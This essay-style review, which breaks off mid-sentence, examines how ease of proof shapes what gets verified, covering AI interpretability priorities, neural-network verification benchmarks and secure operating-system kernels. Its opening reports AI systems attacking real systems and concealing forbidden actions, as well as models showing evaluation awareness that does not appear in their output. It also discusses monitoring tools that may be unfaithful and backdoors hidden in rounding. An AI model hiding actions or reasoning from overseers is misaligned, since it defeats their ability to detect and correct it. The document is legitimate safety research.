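For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The main applications are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

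Lindsey cites safety needs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. But tractability mattered too, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is working better.

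The team seems to have chosen its subjects for their importance to safety and its methods for their tractability. It could have continued with behaviours as simple as closing a quotation mark if tractability were all that mattered. But it gave less attention to full explanations partly because they are difficult, even though only a full explanation would cover dangers that nobody has named yet. The 18-month limit also counts against any property that would take longer to learn how to study. Because this is the team's own account of its decision, it can't show how much each reason mattered.

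Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that an influential example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised that it was being evaluated. Using proxy tasks that can be tested on current models could still favour whatever is easy to measure, but the team picks those tasks to represent a safety problem.

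Both teams had mostly been studying ordinary models, so they weren't giving up on models built to be understood when they used ordinary ones again in their new work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases of evaluation awareness that didn't appear in the model's output, and corroborated them with other methods. So researchers are already using models that weren't designed to be easy to read to study the safety-relevant behaviour that Gao and colleagues left for later.

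Rudin warned against this kind of approach, in which a second model explains the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. It rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and a description could achieve this partly through wording choices that mean nothing to a human reader, much as concept scores can carry information in their decimals. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

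## Which properties neural-network verifiers are used to check

The problems people give to verifiers show more directly than training experiments which properties get checked. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) complain in *The CAISAR Platform* that the field "remains primarily centered on robustness properties". Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) likewise call local robustness the most widely studied property in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call work on properties that compare several runs of a network "much underexplored". However, none of the three groups counted papers, and two were presenting tools for the properties they consider neglected.

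Alberti and colleagues give two reasons for the focus. Images and text contain so many numbers that it is often impractical to write down what a network should do with them, whereas local robustness needs only an example and a distance. They also blame the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, whose designers had local robustness in mind. In their account, a VNN-LIB specification for a network with input $x$ and output $y$ amounts to

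$$a_i \le x_i \le b_i \ \text{ for all } i \;\Longrightarrow\; c_j \le y_j \le d_j \ \text{ for all } j, \ \text{ and } \ y_p \le y_k \ \text{ for all } k \in K.$$

If the input lies in a certain box, each output must lie between two limits, and output $p$ must be no larger than certain other outputs. The competition's version is a little more flexible because it also allows conditions joined by "or".

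Monotonicity doesn't fit this form. If a network predicts how long a machine part will last, more wear should never increase the prediction. Checking that means comparing two runs of the same network. Global robustness has the same problem, since it requires any two similar inputs to produce similar outputs. People worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a verifier then can't reuse results from one copy for the other, and that the merged file isn't the one in use. The old language therefore made such properties harder to check but didn't rule them out.

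Fixing the language seems to have taken few people. In July 2025, Daggitt told the field's mailing list that two master's students were working on a new version with help from the original team (*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, 2025). Daggitt announced the finished standard that December (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). The competition had used the old version since its second edition, in 2021. It may have lasted that long because few people badly needed the missing properties, or because nobody earned much credit for improving a shared format.

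### A count of the 2025 benchmarks

The VNN-COMP competition offers a way to test the complaint. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks and describes 22 of them. The table puts each of the 22 in one of three groups. A benchmark counts as robustness if the network's answer must stay correct under every allowed change to a given example, whether the change is to pixels, a camera's position or the wording of a sentence. It counts as a verifier test if its networks were generated or rewritten purely to test verifiers. The rest count as application properties, including one benchmark that mixes robustness with other properties. The last column gives the number of problems in the same benchmarks in 2026, from Ladner and colleagues.

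| Group | Benchmarks | In the main track, 2025 | Proposed by teams that build verifiers | Problems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA, MetaRoom, Dist Shift, safeNLP, ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, YOLO | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2,167 |
| Application properties | ACAS Xu, cGAN, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, Collins RUL, cersyve, ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 684 |
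| Verifier tests | SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU, TLL Verify Bench, Relusplitter | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 312 |

Robustness is the largest group, but it makes up less than half of the benchmarks. Three of the ten robustness benchmarks go beyond changes to individual pixels. The application properties vary widely. One benchmark tests whether predictions for a power grid stay close to its physical limits, and another tests whether a database network's errors stay within bounds. The aerospace company Collins proposed a benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components that includes monotonicity as a property.

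ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories. The competition checks four of the benchmark's ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the original properties, so in this case people who knew the application decided what was worth proving.

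The competition's scoring gives a team that wants to win little reason to specialise in robustness, although the complaint looks stronger when problems are counted instead of benchmarks. The 2026 competition kept all 25 benchmarks and added five. At least 60% of its 3,618 problems concern robustness, including 1,080 in safeNLP alone. But the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however many problems the benchmark contains, so the 12 problems in cersyve, which concern safe control, are worth as much to a team as all of safeNLP's.

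The range has also grown since 2020, when most VNN-COMP benchmarks were image classifiers and ACAS Xu was the exception, according to that year's repository. If easy proofs were steadily pushing other properties out, the competition would probably have narrowed as the tools improved.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

Tool developers have had a formal say in the choice of benchmarks since 2024, when the VNN-COMP competition first split them into two tracks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Anyone may propose a benchmark, but each tool team then gets one vote, as the organisers explained in 2025. Benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for enter the main track, and the rest go to an extended track, which is scored separately.

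The vote doesn't seem to favour robustness. In 2025, the main track included six of the ten robustness benchmarks and six of the eight application benchmarks. Teams seem to have cared more about whether their tools could handle the networks. The benchmarks they left out included ones with vision transformers, a power-grid network with trigonometric functions and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The one clear exception was a drone-stability benchmark, which they left out even though its network is tiny and simple. By 2026, all seven of the described benchmarks that had missed the main track were in it, according to Ladner and colleagues' statistics for each track, though a second table in their report still shows the old assignments.

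The 2026 vote gives better evidence of selection. The four benchmarks that exist only in the new version of VNN-LIB all went to the extended track. They cover monotonicity in ACAS Xu, a comparison between ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, a nonlinear cruise-control problem and a network with several kinds of input. Each got votes from fewer than half the teams, perhaps because many tools couldn't yet read all of the new version. The effect may be temporary, since the organisers plan to move entirely to the new version in 2027.

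In 2025, 13 of the 22 benchmarks came from people who build verifiers. Seven of those 13 concern robustness, compared with three of the nine from other people. This is consistent with developers choosing problems that suit their methods, but with so few benchmarks the difference could easily be chance.

### Systems changed to suit the tools

The labels in the table can make a benchmark sound closer to a real application than it is. In several cases, the proposers changed the network or the specification so that verifiers could handle them, and they explained the changes openly.

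The vision transformers' proposers, for example, cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with a simpler operation. One of the two networks, trained on attacked images at an epsilon of 2/255, classifies 59.78% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 88.67% for the adversarially trained network in CTBENCH at the same epsilon. The proposers also left out most images on which an attack succeeded, as well as those that a simple verifier could already handle. That makes the benchmark more useful for comparing tools, but the share of problems a tool solves therefore doesn't measure how robust the transformer is.

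For YOLO, an object detector, the proposers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, similar to how the database application's tree of networks was replaced. The drone benchmark uses a small ReLU network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so that the verifier doesn't have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof of stability therefore applies to the approximation, and someone would still have to show that the real drone behaves enough like it.

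MetaRoom tests a different kind of property, whether a robot indoors still recognises an object after its camera moves or turns. This is a realistic concern, but the benchmark's movements are of the order of 0.00001 metres, or a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers that distance in 10 microseconds. A proof for such a small movement gives almost no assurance about a robot that drives across a room.

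In the power-grid benchmark, the proposers set the size of the changes and the tolerated violation by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes the problems suitably hard, but an engineer would base the tolerance on how much overload a line can take, which might be a very different number.

All of this is normal for a benchmark, whose purpose is to compare tools. Harm would result if people treated a solved benchmark as evidence about the original system, but the competition reports don't show anyone doing so.

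### From honest chatbots to boxes of numbers

The safeNLP benchmark starts from one of the most important concerns in the competition, that a chatbot might not admit to being a machine. Its proposers point out that European Union law requires chatbots to disclose this when asked, and they want guarantees, formal if possible, that the disclosure will be accurate. They also worry about harmful medical advice, for which they use a second set of sentences. Turning the concern about disclosure into a property that a verifier can check takes several steps.

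The proposal first replaces the chatbot with a classifier. The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains questions that people might ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine, and the classifier only has to label such questions positive. This leaves out the original concern, which was the chatbot's answer. A chatbot could recognise the question and still lie. The classifier is meant to be used as a filter in a larger system, so someone would also have to check that the system responds correctly when the filter is triggered.

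Next, they generate variations of each positive sentence that should keep its meaning, either by changing characters or words or by having the language model Vicuna rewrite the whole sentence. People will ask in ways that these methods never produce, and a rewrite may accidentally change the meaning.

Another language model, Sentence-BERT, then turns each variation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the benchmark, an embedding has 30 numbers, so each sentence is a point in 30-dimensional space. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, so if Sentence-BERT places an unusual wording of the question far from the others, the verifier won't detect the problem.

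The proposers then draw the smallest box that contains all the variations of a sentence. If each sentence were represented by two numbers, the variations (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9) would give a box from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. The box also contains (0.4, 0.9), which may not correspond to any sentence. In 30 dimensions, a box has more than a billion corners, and nearly all of them will be combinations that no variation produced. The specification therefore requires the right label for many points that no user's question will ever reach, but doesn't cover a real question just outside the box.

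Finally, the verifier checks a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. It has 20 seconds per box to prove that every point inside gets the positive label. The boxes surround only positive sentences, so a classifier that labelled every sentence positive would pass all the tests but be useless as a filter. Measuring accuracy on negative sentences would expose this, so the proof needs a conventional test alongside it.

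A successful proof therefore establishes that a small classifier gives one label throughout a box of numbers, which is much less than showing that a chatbot is honest. The proposers chose the subject for its importance to safety. They rejected film reviews, which most earlier work on verifying language classifiers had used, because these had no clear connection to safety. In this case, the limits of verification narrowed the property after people had chosen an important topic. The same people could also ask a chatbot a thousand versions of the question and read its answers, which would give a weaker guarantee about a much more relevant behaviour.

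### The verified network and the deployed one

Even when nobody simplifies a network, the verified copy may differ from the running system. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities people care about and the numbers a network receives. If a network expects speeds divided by 100, but the specification covers inputs from 50 to 60 instead of 0.5 to 0.6, the verifier may correctly prove a property of inputs that never occur. Similarly, if "no" is encoded as 0 and "yes" as 1, a specification that allows every value in between can fail because of a meaningless input like 0.97.

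The implementation gap is the difference between the verified file and the program that runs. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and the standard file format for networks doesn't specify that order. Graphics processors may also switch between algorithms for the same layer. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with backdoors that are undetectable to anyone who ignores rounding. So the gap could matter for security, even if ordinary rounding errors are tiny.

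This problem arose in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. With the tolerance, the number of results counted as wrong or lacking a counterexample rose from 5 to 17 for the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and from 2 to 20 for CORA. The winner had none under either scoring.

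Under the 2026 rules, a tool gets full points for a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001, but it can't overturn another tool's proof with one. Ladner and colleagues concede that under any such rule, borderline results still depend on the software and hardware. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But a proof about the network alone doesn't cover other parts of the system, which can matter more. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between image-recognition systems when the comparison included camera noise and image processing.

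### Properties beyond robustness

Some verification work already covers much more than small changes to an example. The cersyve benchmark concerns controllers for physical systems, each paired with a network that marks out a set of safe states. The verifier must prove that every state in the set obeys the safety constraint and that the controller never takes the system out of the set. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely, even though the verifier checks only single steps. The proof covers the whole bounded space of states, but it depends on a correct model of how the system moves, and the systems have only two to six state variables.

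The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference between the groups in the table. Five of the eight application benchmarks have six or fewer inputs, while the robustness benchmarks have between 784 and about 150,000, except for safeNLP, which has 30. People can say what an aircraft should do at a given distance and speed, and a verifier can divide the ranges of five inputs into small pieces. Neither is true of the pixels in a photograph. This supports the first reason that Alberti and colleagues give, and suggests that a better specification language alone won't produce rich specifications for images.

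Better specification languages help with smaller systems. Alberti and colleagues built CAISAR, a platform on which a user can require, for example, that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125 when their five inputs are between 0 and 1. CAISAR builds parts of the specification into a new network and sends that to any of nine existing verifiers. This automates a workaround that people had done by hand and probably reduces mistakes, but the verifier still checks a modified network. Vehicle, a second language, reduces the embedding gap by letting the user write a property in physical units and specify the conversion, from which it generates the low-level problem. Vehicle can also pass the result to a proof about a larger program, though it works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

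Researchers are also developing verifiers that compare several runs of a network. Fukuda and colleagues test global robustness on 817 problems, using a method that tracks how each neuron's value differs between two runs and considers positive and negative differences separately. The method is incomplete, but it solved more problems than earlier methods that split on each neuron's own value.

A study of gliding drones shows where the limits still lie. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied tiny drones modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The drone should follow a sloping line, on which its height $x_6$ equals minus its horizontal position $x_5$. Ideally, they would have proved that from any starting state, after some time $t^*$, the drone stays within a small distance $y^*$ of that line for ever:

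$$|x_6(t) + x_5(t)| \le y^* \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*.$$

No available tool could prove this property. Marabou, the verifier Kessler and colleagues used through Vehicle, can't handle the differential equations that describe the flight. CORA can, but only over a limited time. They therefore split the problem into two simpler ones, using Marabou to check the network without the flight dynamics and CORA to check it with the dynamics over a limited time. This is direct evidence of selection, because they recorded both the property they wanted to prove and the weaker ones they checked instead. It also shows that wanting a proof made them state the stronger property.

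The VNN-COMP competition mostly tests checks on a network's output for a given input, whereas the ARCH-COMP competition tests checks on how a system behaves over time with a network in control, as Sasaki and others explain in a 2026 report on ARCH-COMP. The ACAS Xu properties are of the first kind. They concern the network's advice at a single moment, so proving all of them wouldn't show that two aircraft avoid each other. In 2026, four tools took part in the ARCH-COMP category for networks in control, compared with 13 in VNN-COMP.

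Building tools for neglected properties may soon take less work. Two developers wrote the verifier vibecheck over two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. They entered it in every benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026, where it came second. If AI can produce competitive verifiers that quickly, the main constraint will increasingly be skill in deciding what to specify.

### What people would have checked otherwise

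Benchmark counts can't show what people would have checked without verifiers. A company's entry in the competition would be the same whether it cancelled its simulations after a successful proof or kept them.

The competition also omits work that companies keep private, because proposers must be able to publish both the network and its properties. Alberti and colleagues say that companies have used CAISAR on systems that aren't public. Those companies may check a wider range of properties than researchers do, because they know what their systems are for, or they may ask only for robustness, because a regulator or customer recognises the term. VNN-COMP began in 2020, a few years after the first neural-network verifiers appeared, so it has no record of how the same teams checked their systems before they had verifiers.

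## How proof shaped secure operating systems from the 1970s to the 1990s

Computer scientists were arguing about design for verification four decades before VNN-COMP began. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) held that "ease of formal verification should not dominate program language design". Their main argument was that nobody would read the proof of a program, so nobody would have good reason to believe it. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof. Mathematicians, by contrast, believe a theorem once colleagues have read the proof, reworked it and used the result elsewhere, which is also how they find mistakes. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw.

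This argument is weaker now, because a computer can check a long proof that no person would read. De Millo and colleagues ruled out automatic verifiers for real programs, but people have since verified whole operating-system kernels.

De Millo and colleagues' objections about specifications have held up better. Requirements start out informal, and no proof covers the step from them to the specification. The specifications of real systems are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They also cited an estimate that over half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. If they were right, a team that checked only what it could prove would leave over half of such a system's code unchecked.

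De Millo and colleagues also warned that people who believe a system is provably right tend to remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers expected people to verify every Euclid program, so they made no special provision for handling run-time errors. If a specification left out a case, a Euclid program would presumably have been less able to handle it than an ordinary program. This side effect comes from reading too much into a proof, but De Millo and colleagues didn't report any failure that resulted from it.

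The 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues drew a number of letters, which its journal printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) takes its title from a complaint by a colleague of an editor who was reprinting the paper. Even if De Millo and colleagues were right about specifications, a proof can still rule out mistakes in the code.

In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that no proof could completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it, but a program also has to run on a physical machine. A proof that an algorithm sorts a list can't stop a faulty chip from returning the list in the wrong order. Advocates of verification replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals, which had never included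 an absolute guarantee.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gave a shorter reply to Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is always true, such as "the program either stops or doesn't", the proof takes one step, so verification is possible. This answers Fetzer, but it also shows that a proof establishes little when the specification is weak.

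### Two rules for keeping secrets

While this argument went on, the US military was paying for operating systems designed so that their security could be proved. By the late 1960s several people could use one computer at the same time, and the military wanted to keep classified data on machines that people without clearance also used. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount that "tiger teams" trying to break into existing systems seemed always to succeed, even after expensive repairs. A failed attack wouldn't have shown that a system was secure, since the team might just have lacked skill or imagination.

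Roger Schell, an Air Force major, wanted a firmer basis for security than trying to outwit attackers. He proposed a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that would check every request for data. Evaluators could then compare the kernel with a mathematical model of security.

The model that came to dominate was the work of David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at the Mitre Corporation, between 1972 and 1976. Every subject $s$ (a user or a running program) and every object $o$ (such as a file) has a level $L$. Suppose the levels are 0 for unclassified, 1 for confidential, 2 for secret and 3 for top secret. In simplified form, the rules are:

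$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } L(o) \le L(s), \qquad s \text{ may write to } o \text{ only if } L(o) \ge L(s).$$

The first rule, no reading up, already applied to paper documents. The second, no writing down, deals with Trojan horses, programs that secretly do something harmful. Suppose an officer with secret clearance opens a secret report in a text editor, and the editor quietly copies the report into an unclassified file. The first rule doesn't prevent this, because the editor runs with the officer's clearance. But copying the report means writing from level 2 to level 0, so the kernel blocks it. A proof about the kernel, one small program, therefore removes the need to inspect the editor and most of the other software on the machine. In this respect, designing for verification covered far more than inspection could have.

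Bell and LaPadula also showed that a system stays secure indefinitely if it starts in a secure state and every change it allows follows the rules, so it was enough to check single steps. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel that followed the model would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

The model was harder to apply. A program that manages printing must read top-secret files to print them, so under the second rule it could never send an unclassified document to an unclassified printer's queue. Designers had to exempt such programs, called "trusted subjects", from the rule and show separately that the programs never mixed levels.

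Covert channels were a worse problem. These are ways of passing information that fall outside the model's definitions of reading and writing. For example, most systems stop one user from changing a file while another is reading it. A top-secret program can therefore open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, while an unclassified program keeps trying to write to the file and notes whether it succeeds. At an illustrative ten signals a second, a page of 2,000 characters would leak in about 27 minutes, and neither program would break either rule. Designers couldn't remove every such channel, and blocking them often slowed the system badly for legitimate users, so one team settled for limiting them to "acceptable bandwidths".

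So the term "penetration-proof" overstated what the model guaranteed, at least for anyone who took it to mean that no secret could leak. Bell and LaPadula had been more careful and had themselves raised the issues of trusted subjects and covert channels.

### What the Orange Book required

In 1983 the Department of Defense turned these ideas into grades for commercial products. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, ran from division D, for minimal protection, up to class A1. Division C let users decide who could see their files, and division B added compulsory rules based on classification levels. For A1, developers had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, then prove that the design satisfied the model, but they only had to show informally that the code matched the design.

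*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a still higher class, A2, which appeared in the drafts and would have required proofs about the code. The published version reduced it to a section speculating about what might come later. In one of the few early verification projects to be finished, a communications program of just over 4,000 lines, highly trained specialists managed two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 35 to 106 years for the 48,785 executable statements of a kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation was building, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. The weak tools therefore limited how deep the proofs went but didn't change which property they were about.

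Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built an important theorem prover, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof" because nobody had shown that the running program followed the design. Peter Neumann, at the research institute SRI, thought the compromise was sensible. He argued that a proof about code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design.

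Boyer and Moore's worry was realistic. On early projects at the System Development Corporation, one team wrote the code and another wrote the formal specification. The code kept changing and nobody updated the design documents, so the second team ended up deriving the specification from the code. De Millo and colleagues had warned that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently. The company did better with Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network. On that project, the formal team also had to read the design documents and code, and it found problems early.

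The government asked for more than proof. A1 also required developers to use formal methods to analyse covert channels, and even classes that involved no proof required documents describing tests of the security features. NIST (1985), the US standards agency, lists a companion guide on formal verification systems and others on controlling changes to a system, delivering it without tampering and running it securely. These requirements count against the idea that the Orange Book led developers to check only what they could prove.

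### A kernel built for proof

The best-documented attempt at A1 is Digital's kernel for its VAX computers, which Karger, Zurko and colleagues (1990) describe in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. The kernel made one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine ran an ordinary operating system, either Digital's VMS or its version of Unix, and the kernel controlled what the machines could share. Customers could therefore keep using large amounts of software that nobody could have verified.

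The engineers built the kernel in layers, each of which could call only the layers below it. This simplified the specification and let them test each layer without the ones above. They left out features that would have complicated the kernel. For example, it couldn't run inside one of its own virtual machines, and its files couldn't grow after creation. It also didn't move memory to disk when memory ran short, which limited the number of virtual machines but made the system faster. Even so, it had nearly 50,000 statements, whereas Mitre's demonstration kernel of the 1970s had about 1,000 instructions.

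Users lost some convenience. Karger and colleagues wrote that satisfying the A1 criteria "takes precedence over all other efforts", and that an interface made only of trusted code can't be as easy to use as an ordinary one. They avoided much of this inconvenience by letting the ordinary operating systems handle administrative commands. For sensitive commands, the user then pressed a key that connected the terminal directly to the kernel and confirmed the command there. The kernel ran at 30% to 90% of the capacity of VMS running on its own. Running virtual machines must account for some of that loss, but Karger and colleagues don't separate it from the loss caused by designing for proof.

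Alongside the proof work, engineers reviewed every code change and ran a standard set of tests at least once in most weeks, plus a 30-hour set every two weeks. They also planned tests in which people would try to break into the system. Writing the formal specification had already exposed several bugs, although the proofs weren't finished. Karger and colleagues thought that having one person write the code and another specify it would be valuable "even if no proofs were ever done". This is the team's own favourable account, but it gives a specific example of design for verification widening what people checked.

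A small kernel also helped keep out malicious software planted by someone with access to the code, a danger the proof didn't cover. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back at an assessment of Multics, an operating system with unusually good security for its time. The assessment showed that someone could plant malicious software, such as a trap door (a secret way in), and they consider this much more important than any individual flaw it found. A proof about a design can't reveal a trap door in the code, but a kernel needs fewer programmers than a whole operating system, so it is easier to control who touches it. Digital, for example, kept its development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory.

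Digital conceived the project in 1981, began full trials with outside users in late 1989 and cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told Pottinger that the market was too small. The VAX models the system ran on were ageing, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Export controls would probably have blocked many foreign sales. Some of the engineers, however, thought there were enough buyers.

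Other companies had similar trouble. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. Honeywell's marketing staff later estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, the class below, so the company gave up further formal work. Lipner's table of Orange Book evaluations from 1984 to 1998 lists 76, of which four are at A1 and 32 are at C2, which required no proof. So few companies attempted A1 that pursuing it can't have drawn much of the industry's effort away from other kinds of checking, although it may have affected researchers more.

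### Secrecy and the other meanings of security

A common criticism was that security had come to mean confidentiality. MacKenzie and Pottinger, citing David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 comparison of commercial and military policies, explain that banks worried more about integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes to data. A clerk who changes a balance from $100 to $10,000 reveals no secret. The Bell-LaPadula rules even let someone with no clearance overwrite a top-secret file, because they allow writing to higher levels. The VAX kernel closed this gap by generally allowing a subject to write only at its own level.

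Difficulty of proof can't explain why secrecy came before integrity, so that order isn't good evidence that ease of verification determined which property got checked. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at Mitre, published an integrity model that nearly reverses the rules of Bell and LaPadula's secrecy model. A subject may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to data no more trustworthy than itself. A tool that can check one model's pair of inequalities can check the other's, and the VAX kernel enforced both models.

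The explanation may work better for Clark and Wilson's kind of integrity. They wanted data to change only through approved transactions, with different people responsible for different steps. What counts as a proper transaction depends on the business, so nobody could specify it once for every computer, whereas the military's classification levels were the same everywhere.

John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued in 1985 that the formal definition failed even as an account of secrecy. He described a "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level. If it holds a top-secret war plan and a visitor without clearance requests anything, the plan's level drops from 3 to 0 and the visitor can read it. Every state still obeys both rules, because 0 is neither above nor below 0, so McLean claimed that the system would count as secure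 under Bell and LaPadula's theorem.

Whether System Z refutes the model is still disputed, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. A rule that security levels never change would exclude System Z, but armed forces need to declassify documents. The VAX kernel let only users with a special privilege lower the secrecy of data, and it recorded each use of that privilege. This is reasonable in practice, but it relies on those users' judgement, which no proof about the kernel covers.

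McLean found the problem by studying the formal definition, which is easier when a definition is precise. Other researchers used formal methods to specify more. In Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's noninterference model, nothing one group of users does may affect what another group can see. The model covers covert channels, which people had previously analysed separately. Honeywell used it for a later system, though critics said it worsened the conflict between security and useful features.

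### What the military wanted before it had proofs

The military seems to have chosen secrecy as the property it wanted before researchers looked for a way to prove it. Lipner reports that by 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to handle occasional classified missions on a computer that people without clearance would also use. By then, a Defense Department task force had written down the rule against reading up, adapting it from the rules for documents. Bell and LaPadula's work and the first big verification projects came later.

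Blacker is better evidence that proof narrowed which properties were formally checked. It needed to be secure both as a computer system and as a means of encrypted communication, and its developers first considered a single policy to cover both. They decided that this was "beyond the state of the art" and more than A1 required. They proved the design only against the traditional Bell-LaPadula model and did no such proof for the communications functions. This resembles the gliding-drone study, in which the researchers recorded both the property they wanted and the weaker ones they could check. Blacker's encryption may still have been checked, since the National Security Agency had long experience of evaluating encryption by other means.

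The standard fitted other customers badly. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers, but networks were soon spreading. Banks had no system of clearances, so divisions A and B were of little use to them. Even some military work didn't suit the model. Lipner cites a military email experiment in which a system based on the model was almost unusable.

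Lipner concludes that the Orange Book diverted significant research effort into "blind alleys", including compulsory secrecy rules and formal models of them. This is the most direct claim of crowding out in this history, and it comes from someone who worked on the problem for the Air Force in the early 1970s and later managed Digital's kernel. But Lipner also blames excessive documentation and access controls that customers never used, neither of which has much to do with proof, and doesn't say what the researchers would have worked on instead. Before the kernels, the main alternative was to let tiger teams break in and then repair whatever they found. Schell turned to proof because that approach kept failing.

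## Where formally verified software has failed and where it has held

Proofs under the Orange Book covered a system's design but not its code, because nobody could yet formally verify that much code. By 2009 researchers could verify the code of small systems. People have since tested several programs that came with proofs about their code, and the results give some evidence of where faults remain.

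*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof about code shows that the implementation meets the specification. Faults can remain in the specification, in unverified code, or in the proof's assumptions about the machine. Faults would be concentrated in those places even if everyone tested them thoroughly, because the proof removes faults from everywhere else. So finding faults there doesn't by itself show that the proof drew attention away from those places.

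### A kernel proved down to its C code

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believe is the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. The kernel, also called seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that must run with full access to the hardware. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

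The programmers designed the verified kernel for proof from the start. It used only one processor and responded to interrupts (signals from devices) only at a few chosen points, because proofs are much harder when one task can interrupt another at any moment. Device drivers ran outside the kernel as ordinary programs. The programmers gave up some features of C, such as function pointers. They also wrote a first version in Haskell, which a tool could translate for the theorem prover, and then rewrote it by hand in C.

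Moving a task out of the kernel makes the kernel easier to prove correct, but someone still has to check the task. Klein and colleagues, for example, left memory allocation decisions to programs outside the kernel, and they acknowledge that those programs still have to be trusted.

Their main theorem compares the C code with a specification of what each request to the kernel should do. Let $R$ link a state $\sigma$ of the specification to a matching state $s$ of the C program. In simplified form, the proof shows that

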